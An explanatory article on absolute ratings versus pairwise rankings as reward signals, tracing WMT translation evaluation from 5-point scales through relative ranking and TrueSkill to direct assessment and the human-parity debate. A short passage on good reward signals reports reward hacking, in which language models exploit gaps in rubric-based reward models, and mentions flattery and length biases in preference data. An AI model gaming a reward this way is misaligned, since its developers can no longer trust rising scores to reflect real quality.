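# Absolute Ratings and Relative Rankings as Reward Signals: Evidence from Machine Translation and Language Model Training

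## What are absolute ratings and relative rankings, and how does each become a reward?

Absolute ratings and relative rankings are two ways of recording how good a piece of text is. A judge giving an absolute rating, also called pointwise or cardinal feedback, scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A judge giving a relative ranking compares two or more outputs for the same input and decides which is better; with only two outputs, the result is a pairwise preference. Developers can use either kind of judgment to evaluate a system that writes text, or to train one by turning the judgment into a reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase.

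Machine translation researchers have long compared absolute ratings with relative rankings. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (formerly a workshop), has collected human judgments of translation systems since 2006. Its organisers have changed the protocol more than once, where the protocol is the full procedure, including what judges see, what question they answer, and on what scale. Language model developers face the same choice between ratings and rankings, and they mostly collect comparisons.

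### What the judge sees and does

A translation judge works from a source, the text in its original language, and may also see a reference, a translation that a person wrote earlier. Evaluators usually split documents into segments, which are single sentences or short passages, and call the model that produced a translation a system. A metric is a program that scores translations, usually by comparing them with the reference. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the translation and the reference share, and TER counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. Quality estimation scores a translation using only the source.

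Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both ratings and rankings from university students fluent in German and English. One group saw a German sentence from a TED talk with one English translation and picked one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The other group saw two translations and picked the better one, or "no preference". In one sentence, the speaker describes herself as an advocate for patients. One translation has "a patient woman", the other has "the patient's lawyer", and both have shaky grammar. A judge who sees both can pick the second, but a judge who sees only the second has to decide which of the five labels fits a clumsy sentence that gets the key noun right.

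Ratings range from a thumbs-up button through 5-point scales to the continuous 0 to 100 scale that translation researchers call direct assessment. Comparisons may allow or forbid ties, and may record how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 5-point form that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an 8-point form with no midpoint for a tie. Judges answer these forms with a single integer, which is easy to mistake for a rating, but it describes the gap between two answers rather than the quality of one. Judges can also rank longer lists. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

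The winner of a comparison is not necessarily good. Lambert notes that the answers being compared may all be correct or all be wrong. Similarly, Kreutzer and colleagues point out that their students had no way to indicate whether two tied translations were both good or both bad.

### From judgments to a trained model

Developers first collect judgments on a sample of outputs. They then train a reward model on these judgments. This is a separate model that takes an input and an output and predicts, as a single number, how the judges would value that output. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

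Researchers use a reward model because human judgment is slow. Kreutzer and colleagues had judgments on only 800 translations, while translation systems ordinarily train on millions of sentences. A fitted reward model can score as many new translations as the algorithm needs, provided it generalises beyond those 800.

For ratings, the fitting step is ordinary regression. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to minimise the mean squared error:

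$$L_{\text{rating}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s_i-r_\theta(x_i,y_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rated outputs, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input (a source sentence or a prompt), $y_i$ is the output the judges rated, and $s_i$ is its rating, usually an average over several judges. $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$ is the reward model's score for that output, and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. If the judges gave a translation 0.8 and the reward model predicts 0.5, the translation adds 0.09 to the sum.

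Preferences supply no target number, so developers need a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e$ raised to a score, so that scores can take any value, gives the form in common use:

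$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ for input $x$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal scores the probability is 0.5; a lead of one point makes it 0.73, and a lead of three points 0.95. Lambert derives the training loss from this by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable:

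$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x_j,y_j^{+})-r_\theta(x_j,y_j^{-})\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs, $y_j^{+}$ is the output that the judge chose in pair $j$, and $y_j^{-}$ is the one the judge rejected. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen output leads by three points the cost is only 0.05, and if it trails by three the cost is 3.05.

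When several people judge the same pair of translations, how often they disagree indicates the size of the preference, which no single judge reported. Kreutzer and colleagues use the share of votes for each translation as the target. The loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals that share, so a 73% majority corresponds to a reward gap of about one point and a 90% majority to a gap of 2.2.

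Developers have extended the formula to richer judgments, but none of the extensions has become standard. A ranking of several answers can be split into pairs or used whole through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. Developers usually discard the strength of a preference, but Meta's Llama 2 used it. Its loss included a margin that required a larger gap in reward between answers rated 5 and 2 than between answers rated 5 and 4. According to Lambert, the Llama team dropped the margin in the next version after its benefits shrank with scale.

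A reward model trained on pairs can still score one output at a time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish such pointwise models from pairwise ones, which take two answers and return the better. The type of judgment collected and the type of output the reward model gives are therefore separate choices, so a system that "uses pairwise feedback" may have either kind of reward model.

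### Two prompts, four answers, two judges

An invented example shows what information ratings and rankings each preserve. Prompt 1 is an easy sentence with two good translations, A and B. Prompt 2 is dense legal prose with two bad translations, C and D. Ana and Ben rate all four translations from 0 to 100. They see the same differences in quality, but Ben scores every translation 20 points lower than Ana does.

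| Output | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Standardised rating (same for both) | Preference (same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, A | 90 | 70 | +1.18 | A over B |
| Prompt 1, B | 80 | 60 | +0.78 | |
| Prompt 2, C | 40 | 20 | −0.78 | C over D |
| Prompt 2, D | 30 | 10 | −1.18 | |

The preference column contains one win for each prompt and nothing more. Anyone who had only that column could not tell that A and B are good and that C and D are bad. The same blindness is visible in the loss. Take a reward model that scores A and B at 101 and 100, and C and D at 1 and 0. Now swap the levels, so that A and B get 1 and 0 while C and D get 101 and 100. Each winner still leads by one point, so the Bradley-Terry loss is exactly the same, although the second model puts both bad translations a hundred points above the good ones. In symbols, for any constant $c$,

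$$\sigma\bigl((r_1+c)-(r_2+c)\bigr)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

and since the two outputs in a pair always answer the same prompt, $c$ can be different for every prompt. As Liu and colleagues put it, the objective constrains only relative differences. The squared-error loss has no such freedom, because each score has its own target. In practice a single network scores every prompt, so its levels are unlikely to be as wild as in this example. But nothing in the preference data corrects them when they drift.

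How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. If the algorithm samples several outputs for one prompt and shifts probability towards the better ones, a constant added to all their scores cancels out on average, though it may make the updates noisier. The constant does not cancel when scores from different prompts are used together, such as when a developer keeps only the best tenth of a dataset or rejects every answer below some threshold. Learning from a fixed log of past outputs can raise the same problem. In the version that Kreutzer and colleagues tested, translations of different sentences share a fixed total probability within each batch of training data, so raising the reward of one sentence by a constant changes what the system learns.

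Ratings record how good a translation is, but they also reflect Ben's harshness. Suppose that, to save money, only one judge rates each translation. Ben gives A 70 and Ana gives B 80. Both judges think A is better, but a reward model fitted to these scores would learn that B is better. If either judge had compared the two directly, the harshness would have cancelled out, because it affects both translations equally.

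The standard repair is to standardise each judge's ratings. From every rating, subtract that judge's own mean, then divide by that judge's own standard deviation:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\bar{s}_j}{d_j}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s rating of output $i$, $\bar{s}_j$ is the average of all the ratings judge $j$ gave, and $d_j$ is their standard deviation. Ana's mean is 60 and Ben's is 40, and both have a standard deviation of about 25.5, so their standardised ratings coincide. The division takes care of a different habit. A cautious judge who gave 65, 60, 40 and 35 would end up with the same four values. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised their students' ratings in this way, averaged them across students, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For the four translations here, that would give 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

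Standardisation assumes that the judges saw a comparable mix of outputs. If Ben had rated only A and B, and Ana only C and D, each would have had one rating above their own mean and one below. The standardised values would be +1 and −1 for both prompts, and the ratings would carry no more information than the preferences do. So a campaign that uses standardisation has to spread good and bad outputs evenly over its judges and give each judge enough outputs for a stable mean.

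Preferences are immune to only one kind of bias. If Ana cares most about accuracy and Ben about fluency, they will choose different winners, and there is no average score for each judge to subtract. Kreutzer and colleagues note that because their pairwise data can't be normalised, individual rating habits can reduce agreement more than they do with absolute ratings.

### Thurstone's hypothesis

Many researchers also expect preferences to work better than ratings because people are supposed to compare more reliably than they score. They tend to trace this idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* presents a model for turning comparisons into measurements, but it does not argue that comparing is better than scoring. The model starts from the observation that a person's impression of the same item varies from one occasion to the next. Two items that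 are close together will therefore sometimes switch order, and the proportion of times that one beats the other shows how far apart they are.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone tried this on 266 University of Chicago students. They compared all 171 pairs of 19 criminal offences, underlining the more serious one in each pair and guessing when they saw no difference. If 90% of judges put crime A above crime B, and 55% put B above C, then A and B must lie much further apart than B and C. Thurstone converted proportions into distances with the normal curve, where Bradley and Terry use $\sigma$, but the logic is the same. The scale predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

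Thurstone's study differs from reward modelling in which items were compared, and this explains the missing constant. His judges compared every offence with every other, so the comparisons fixed a single scale with one arbitrary zero, which Thurstone placed at vagrancy. Judges of language models compare answers only within a prompt, so their data fix a separate scale for each prompt, with its own arbitrary zero.

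The same theory gives a reason for caution about the supposed advantage. A comparison involves two impressions, and so, as Thurstone stressed, two errors. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the typical sizes of the fluctuations for the two items (these sigmas have nothing to do with the function $\sigma$ above), and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the perceived difference fluctuates by

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

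If the errors on two items are independent and equal in size, the error on the difference between them is 1.41 times the error on a single item. Comparing is more precise than rating only if the two errors largely cancel. Thurstone described how this could happen when a judge in a generous mood sees both items as a little better than usual. He also described a contrast effect that would increase the error, in which a fine item makes the one beside it look worse. The theory does not determine which effect is larger for translations or chatbot answers.

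Thurstone later came closer to the popular claim. In *The Measurement of Value*, he called paired comparison "a far more sensitive method" for appraising attitudes than scales made of statements, though one with narrower use. Those scales differ from a judge's score out of 100, so even this is indirect support. The claim that people judge text more reliably by comparing than by scoring is best treated as a hypothesis that experiments on translation and chatbot answers can test.

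### Measuring agreement

Testing it requires a measure of reliability that works for both kinds of judgment. Simple percentages of agreement mislead, because judges who label at random will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between judges on the same items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if chance had produced the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

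Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six of the ten, which is barely better than chance because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 44% of the time, and Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095.

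For ratings, alpha usually squares the difference between scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a disagreement of 1, and a 1 against a 5 as a disagreement of 16. Ana's and Ben's raw ratings have an alpha of 0.77, even though they view the translations identically, and standardising the ratings raises it to 1. The same formula can measure a judge's agreement with their own earlier answers (intra-rater agreement) instead of agreement between people (inter-rater agreement), by treating the judge's two sittings as two judges.

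Alpha depends on how varied the items are. Judges who always score within five points of each other will get a high alpha on a mixture of excellent and terrible translations, and a low one when all the translations are about equally good. Alpha also depends on how the distance between two judgments is measured. Krippendorff computes it for one small dataset, treating the data as unordered categories, as ranks and as numbers, and gets 0.74, 0.82 and 0.85. Studies use different versions of alpha for ratings and for preferences, so a gap of a few hundredths between the two protocols means little. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, labels values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair" and those above 0.8 "near-perfect", but warns that the right threshold may depend on the context.

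### What makes a good reward signal

A protocol must first be reliable, meaning that judges agree with each other and are consistent in their own judgments, because noisy judgments produce a noisy reward. Reliability is not enough, however, because judges can share a bias. Lambert lists several biases found in preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. If all the judges favor long answers, they will agree closely despite being biased.

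The two protocols should also be consistent with each other. If the same people rate two answers and also compare them, the higher-rated answer should win the comparison. A judge may give both answers a 3 and still slightly prefer one, which is harmless. It is more serious if the lower-rated answer wins, because then at least one protocol is measuring something other than quality, and the choice of protocol will determine what the language model learns.

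The last test is resistance to exploitation. A reward model stands in for human judges, and optimisation favours outputs that the reward model scores highly, whether or not the judges would. This can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. Liu and colleagues cite a recent case with reward models that grade answers against a written rubric, where language models exploited gaps in the rubric and scored higher without being better overall. Agreement with human judges on a fixed set of outputs cannot rule this out, because training moves the language model towards outputs outside that set. Kreutzer and colleagues limited how far their translation system explored during training to keep it from producing translations unlike those used to train the reward model.

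## Why did translation evaluation move from ratings to rankings, and then back to ratings?

When WMT began in 2006, its judges rated each translation on two 5-point scales, which the Linguistic Data Consortium had developed for evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. Adequacy measured how much of the reference translation's meaning the translation expressed, from "none" (1) through "little", "much" and "most" to "all" (5). Fluency ran from "incomprehensible" (1) to "flawless English" (5). Volunteers put in 180 hours that year, but they produced too few judgments to estimate how reliable the ratings were.

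Judges received almost no instructions for using the scales. Nobody told them how many grammatical errors separate "good" English from "non-native" English, or how to quantify the share of meaning a translation preserved. Many judges invented their own rules of thumb, or used the scores to rank the translations on the screen. They also had trouble separating fluency from adequacy. In the 2007 campaign, the two scores correlated so highly that the organisers suspected the distinction was false.

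### The 2007 comparison

If judges were already using the scales to rank, it made sense to ask them for rankings directly. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce et al., 2007) compared three protocols in one campaign. More than 100 people spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments. They rated whole sentences for fluency and adequacy, ranked whole sentences from best to worst, and ranked translations of a highlighted phrase that software had selected from the sentence. In all three tasks, judges saw the source, the reference and up to five systems' translations. To measure agreement within and between judges, the organisers showed each judge 10% of the items twice and drew 40% of the items from a common pool.

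They measured it with kappa, a relative of Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is how often two judgments of the same item match, and $P(E)$ is how often they would match by chance. The organisers set $P(E)$ at 1/5 for the 5-point scales and at 1/3 for rankings, because comparing two translations has three possible outcomes (either one wins, or they tie).

| Protocol | Kappa between judges | Kappa within one judge | Average time |
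|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency rating | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both ratings |
| Adequacy rating | 0.226 | 0.468 | |
| Fluency ratings, converted to rankings | 0.281 | 0.535 | |
| Adequacy ratings, converted to rankings | 0.307 | 0.544 | |
| Sentence ranking | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds |
| Phrase ranking | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds |

Judges who ranked were more consistent and also faster, so the organisers recommended that ranking replace the two scales.

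For whole sentences, though, ranking had only a modest advantage. Kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5, which makes ratings look worse than they are. Converting the ratings to rankings gives a fairer comparison, because it measures only whether two judges put the same pair of translations in the same order. Kappa was then 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, compared with 0.37 for ranking. All three values are "fair" on the scale the organisers cited, although the organisers called the agreement on sentence ranking "moderate". The time saving is also hard to interpret, because judges gave two ratings in 26 seconds but only one rank in 20. Judges also saw the translations they rated beside competing ones, so the experiment did not test rating one translation alone.

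Judging short phrases instead of whole sentences produced the clearest gain. WMT nevertheless settled on whole sentences, and from 2011 to 2013 it used sentence ranking as its only human assessment.

### From ranked sentences to ranked systems

In the mature version of relative ranking, a judge saw a source sentence, a reference and five translations, and ranked each translation from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. Five ranks imply ten pairwise comparisons. If the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, for example, nine pairs have a winner and one is a tie. The organisers counted these as ten judgments, although the judge never considered the pairs one by one.

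They then pooled the comparisons from all the sentences and scored each system by the share of comparisons that it did not lose:

$$\text{score}=\frac{W+T}{W+T+L}$$

where $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the system's wins, ties and losses. The organisers also hid the reference among the five translations as if it were another system, because a judge who clicked at random would fail to rank it highly. In 2010 the reference won or tied 96% of its comparisons.

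The score gives a tie as much credit as a win. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, showed that this changed which of two English–Czech systems came out ahead in the 2010 campaign. CU-Bojar, a research system, won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, and PC-Trans, a commercial one, 62.1%. But PC-Trans won 49.4% outright, and CU-Bojar only 45.0%. CU-Bojar tied about a fifth of the time and PC-Trans about an eighth, probably because PC-Trans was built from different resources and its output looked less like its rivals'. Several similar systems in one campaign could therefore raise each other's scores by tying.

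Bojar and colleagues proposed leaving out ties and using $W/(W+L)$. On the published percentages, this gives 57% for both systems, so the official gap of 3.5 points came entirely from how ties were counted.

### Luck with opponents

A system's score also depends on which competitors it is compared with. Suppose there are four systems, and every judge ranks them in the same order on every sentence: Strong, P, Q, Weak. P and Q each have 20 comparisons, including four with each other, but the random draw gives them different opponents for the other 16.

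| Draw | System | Against Strong | P against Q | Against Weak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 12 losses | 4 wins | 4 wins | 8/20 = 40% |
| First | Q | 4 losses | 4 losses | 12 wins | 12/20 = 60% |
| Second | P | 4 losses | 4 wins | 12 wins | 16/20 = 80% |
| Second | Q | 12 losses | 4 losses | 4 wins | 4/20 = 20% |

In the first draw, Q finishes above P even though P beat Q every time they met. The judges made no errors and never disagreed. Rating each translation would avoid this problem, as long as the other translations on the screen did not influence the judge.

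Real draws were much less lopsided. In the 2010 English–German task, the strongest opponent, the reference, appeared in roughly 19% to 26% of the rankings that included a given system. It was one of four opponents in those rankings, so it accounted for about 5% to 6.5% of the system's comparisons. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top adds about 1.5 percentage points, and a system that loses those extra comparisons instead of winning half of them drops by less than one point. Bojar and colleagues found that English–German systems that met the reference more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43, but over all language pairs the correlation was only −0.11. An effect of under a point can't explain much of the English–German correlation, since scores there were spread over tens of points. It could easily change the order of systems with close scores, though, such as PC-Trans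 in the English–Czech task, which was a tenth of a point behind the University of Edinburgh's system.

### Judges who disagree, and rankings that go in circles

Better scoring formulas cannot make up for unreliable judgments. Bojar and colleagues found a kappa between judges of 0.49 for the 2010 campaign, which fell to 0.44 when they excluded the easy comparisons with the reference. They also objected to the kappa calculation's assumption that chance produces ties a third of the time. Picking two of the five ranks at random produces a tie only a fifth of the time, and real judges tied even less often, in 17% of pairs. Estimating chance agreement from the judges' actual choices lowered kappa to 0.40.

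Agreement fell as sentences got longer. With the reference excluded, agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had twenty. This fits the 2007 result for short phrases and suggests that judges struggle to hold five long translations in mind at once. In one case, two systems produced the same Czech string, and a judge ranked one copy second and the other fifth. When the same judge ranked the same five translations again, they ranked the copies fifth and fourth.

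In a small follow-up experiment, people still often disagreed when they were shown fewer translations. Six people compared CU-Bojar with CU-TectoMT, another Czech system, on 63 sentences, seeing only those two translations. Three preferred CU-Bojar overall and three preferred CU-TectoMT, and all six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. The two systems' main developers were among the six, and each slightly favoured their own system without knowing which translations came from it. Sixty-three sentences are too few to settle which system was better, but the small sample does not explain why people disagreed about the same sentences. Bojar and colleagues concluded that people have different preferences, which no interface would remove.

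The pooled comparisons could also contradict each other. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ordering of the three systems agrees with all three majorities. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, looked for such cycles in 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011 and found them in 16. For each task, he then searched for the ordering that contradicts the evidence least, meaning the one with the smallest total penalty. If 30 judgments favour A over B and 20 favour B over A, an ordering that ranks B above A gets a penalty of 10. Over the 25 tasks, the best orderings had a total penalty of 396, against 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the formula that ignores ties. In one English–Czech task, the system CU-Mareček had beaten every competitor head to head, but the official score ranked it third.

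These totals do not prove that Lopez's orderings are closer to the truth, because he chose them to minimise the quantity he reported. Cycles also do not show that judges' preferences are circular. The hardest case was the 2010 French–English task, with 24 systems and about 28 comparisons for each pair. A system that would beat its rival 55% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of being behind after 28 decided comparisons, so with hundreds of pairs, some cycles are bound to appear by chance. Lopez considered his method far from a complete solution, and suggested that for some tasks the evidence might not support any total order.

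### TrueSkill

From 2014 WMT replaced the simple score with a statistical model that takes the strength of opponents into account. Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted it from TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers had developed to rate players of online games. The model represents each system's ability by a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ for the current estimate and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the uncertainty. After each comparison it updates both. If A beats B, and leaving ties aside, A's new mean is

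$$\mu_A+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\cdot\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},\qquad t=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{c},\qquad c^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+2\beta^2$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $t$, $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$, and $\beta$ is the amount of noise in a single performance. B's mean falls by the corresponding amount, with $\sigma_B^2$ in place of $\sigma_A^2$.

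The fraction $\phi(t)/\Phi(t)$ measures how surprising the win was. If A was already well ahead, with $t=2$, the fraction is 0.06 and the estimate hardly moves. If A was equally far behind, with $t=-2$, it is 2.37, about 40 times as much. In the invented example, P's twelve losses to Strong would soon have almost no effect on its estimate, while its four wins over Q would raise it a lot. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for opponents by the same logic. Both methods give each system a single number, so they treat a cycle as noise.

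The organisers also became more cautious about declaring winners. They recomputed the ranking on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and grouped together systems whose ranges of plausible ranks overlapped. By 2016 they were merging identical translations before showing them to judges, so that no one could rank two copies of the same translation differently.

Judges still often disagreed. Kappa between judges was 0.40 in 2011, 0.33 in 2012, 0.26 in 2013 and 0.37 in 2014. The 2012 and 2013 campaigns included some crowd workers, which may explain part of the dip, but when the campaign returned to researchers in 2014, agreement only rose to its 2007 level. Judges were not very consistent with themselves either, with kappas between 0.41 and 0.58 over the same years. Ranking had replaced rating mainly because it was supposed to be more reliable, but by 2013 judges who ranked translations agreed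 less than the 2007 judges whose ratings the organisers had converted into rankings.

### Direct assessment

Yvette Graham, then at the University of Melbourne, and several colleagues developed direct assessment from 2013 onwards, bringing back ratings but changing almost every detail of the 2006 procedure. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, describes the new procedure. The judge sees one translation per screen and cannot go back to change an earlier score. For adequacy, the reference appears in grey above the translation in black, and the judge moves a slider to show how strongly they agree that the translation conveys the reference's meaning. The slider has 100 points but no visible numbers. For fluency, the judge sees only the translation. Neither task requires knowledge of the source language, so the researchers could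 recruit judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

Crowd workers are cheap, but many are careless, and with ratings there is no right answer to check them against. The usual solution was to compare workers with experts, who didn't agree with each other very well. Graham and colleagues instead tested whether each worker was consistent with themselves. A batch of 100 translations contained 70 system outputs and 30 control items:

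- 10 damaged copies of outputs that were also in the batch
- 10 exact repeats of other outputs
- 10 reference translations.

At least 40 other items separated the two translations in each pair, so workers were unlikely to remember their first score. The researchers damaged translations for the adequacy task by deleting a run of words in proportion to the sentence's length, such as four words from a twelve-word sentence. For the fluency task, they copied two words from the sentence into another part of it.

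A reliable worker should score the damaged copy clearly lower than the original, and score the repeat about the same as before. The researchers kept only workers whose score drop for damaged copies was significantly larger than their score differences on repeats ($p<0.05$). For Spanish–English adequacy, only 94 of 319 workers passed, and the researchers kept 35% of the ratings. Raising the pay made matters worse by attracting more people who clicked through as fast as possible.

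The test allows a worker to be harsh or lenient, as long as they are consistent, because the researchers standardised each worker's ratings afterwards. They included roughly equal numbers of outputs from every system in each batch so that every worker rated a comparable mix of translations. Passing the test does not show whether a worker can tell two good translations apart, which is much harder than noticing that a third of a sentence is missing.

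Averaging reduces the remaining noise. Standardised ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so a system's mean over 1,280 ratings has a standard error of about 0.03. That is small compared with the range of system means in the Spanish–English test, which ran from 0.21 down to −0.54, so one rating per translation is enough to compare systems. Scoring a particular translation reliably, as a reward model must, requires several judges to rate the same sentence so that their errors can cancel. Graham and colleagues therefore used a separate procedure for individual segments, with repeated ratings of each one. If judges' errors are independent, averaging sixteen ratings cuts the error to a quarter of its original size.

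Graham and colleagues compared the protocols by re-evaluating the systems from the 2012 campaign in both directions between Spanish and English. The ratings put the systems in an order similar to the official one but found significant differences between many more pairs. With equal numbers of judgments, 70% of the pairs of Spanish–English systems differed significantly under direct assessment, compared with 20% under relative ranking. For English–Spanish, the figures were 66% and 16%.

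Much of this gap arises because the same ratings can be used to compare a system with every other system. Each Spanish–English system had 475 judgments. If these are ratings, all 475 help to separate it from each competitor, but if they are comparisons, they are spread over eleven competitors, with only about 43 for each. The number of comparisons needed therefore tends to grow with the square of the number of systems. But the researchers used a sign test for the rankings, which counts only direct comparisons between two systems. A model such as TrueSkill also uses results against shared opponents, so the sign test probably exaggerated the disadvantage of ranking as WMT then practised it.

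### The 2016 trial

WMT ran the two protocols side by side in 2016. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that relative ranking with TrueSkill remained the official method, while direct assessment was used as a trial. The ranking campaign had grown very large, with annotators from 33 research groups spending a total of 39 days of round-the-clock work on 32,499 five-way rankings. Researchers did this work themselves because teams had to contribute judgments for every system they entered.

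The two protocols gave very similar results. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, reported these correlations between the systems' scores:

| Translation direction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.997 |
| Finnish–English | 0.996 |
| Turkish–English | 0.988 |
| English–Russian | 0.975 |
| German–English | 0.964 |
| Russian–English | 0.961 |
| Romanian–English | 0.920 |

Correlations this high show that the protocols did not measure very different things, at least when averaged over a whole test set. They are weaker evidence of agreement on close contests, because a few very good and very bad systems can produce a high correlation even if the protocols disagree about all the systems in between. They also don't show whether ratings and rankings of the same sentence would match.

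With so little difference in the results, the main argument for direct assessment became that it took researchers less work. Graham estimated that relative ranking took about eight hours of annotation per system, while the 500 ratings that direct assessment might need took about two and a half. Her conservative estimate was that direct assessment would halve the time. Crowd workers could also judge all the translations into English, leaving researchers to judge only the languages for which too few workers were available. In 2016, those were all the target languages except English and Russian.

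Direct assessment did not repeat its large statistical advantage from the earlier experiment. It found almost as many significant differences between systems as relative ranking did. Graham pointed out that this comparison was unfair to direct assessment. In the ranking data, the organisers had merged identical translations and credited each judgment to every system that produced the sentence, which expanded 325,000 comparisons to 569,000. They had not done the same for the ratings.

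WMT made direct assessment its official protocol in 2017. The arguments for it were cheaper annotation and agreement about system averages, and most of the evidence came from systems whose errors were still easy to see.

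## What went wrong with direct assessment once translations became good?

In 2018, the year after WMT adopted direct assessment, a Microsoft team used it to argue that a machine translation system had caught up with professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al.) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for a system's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations of the same sentences. A noisy evaluation makes parity easier to reach under this definition, because noise makes a real difference harder to detect.

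The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Bilingual crowd workers rated how accurately each English translation conveyed the meaning of a single Chinese sentence. Hassan and colleagues followed WMT's direct assessment procedure, including its checks on careless workers, but showed the workers the source instead of a reference, because a bad reference would distort the ratings. The best Microsoft system averaged a standardised score of 0.237 and the professional translation averaged 0.220, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. The team ran the campaign three times on one set of sentences and once on each of three others, and the professional translation never scored significantly higher.

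### Isolated sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the raters had missed errors that only show up across sentences. They asked professional translators to compare the same professional translation with output from the same Microsoft system, and to pick the better one or declare a tie. Each translator judged both isolated sentences in random order and whole news articles averaging about eight sentences. One group judged adequacy with the Chinese source in view, while another judged fluency from the English alone.

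| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When judging adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between the human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice this inconsistency.

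The experiment was small. The researchers excluded translators who had already seen some of the sentences in full articles, which left only two for the sentence-level adequacy result. But the same two translators preferred the human translation more often when judging articles (58%, leaving out ties) than when judging sentences (46%). Agreement between translators was poor, with a kappa of 0.13 for the adequacy of articles.

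Relative ranking did not solve the problem by itself. Professional translators who compared two versions of an isolated sentence found no difference in adequacy, just as the crowd workers had found none with ratings. The translators found one only when they saw the whole article. The Microsoft evaluation also had crowd workers rate only meaning, which was the system's stronger side. When translators judged fluency, they preferred the human English even for single sentences.

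The choice of raters mattered too. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human translation, the Microsoft system and Google Translate on 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly above the Microsoft system, but the researchers did not. On the TrueSkill scale, the human translation's lead over Microsoft was 18% of its lead over Google Translate for the professionals, and 11% for the researchers. With only five raters, individual taste could explain some of this difference. The researchers were also all native Chinese speakers, whereas one of the professionals was a native English speaker.

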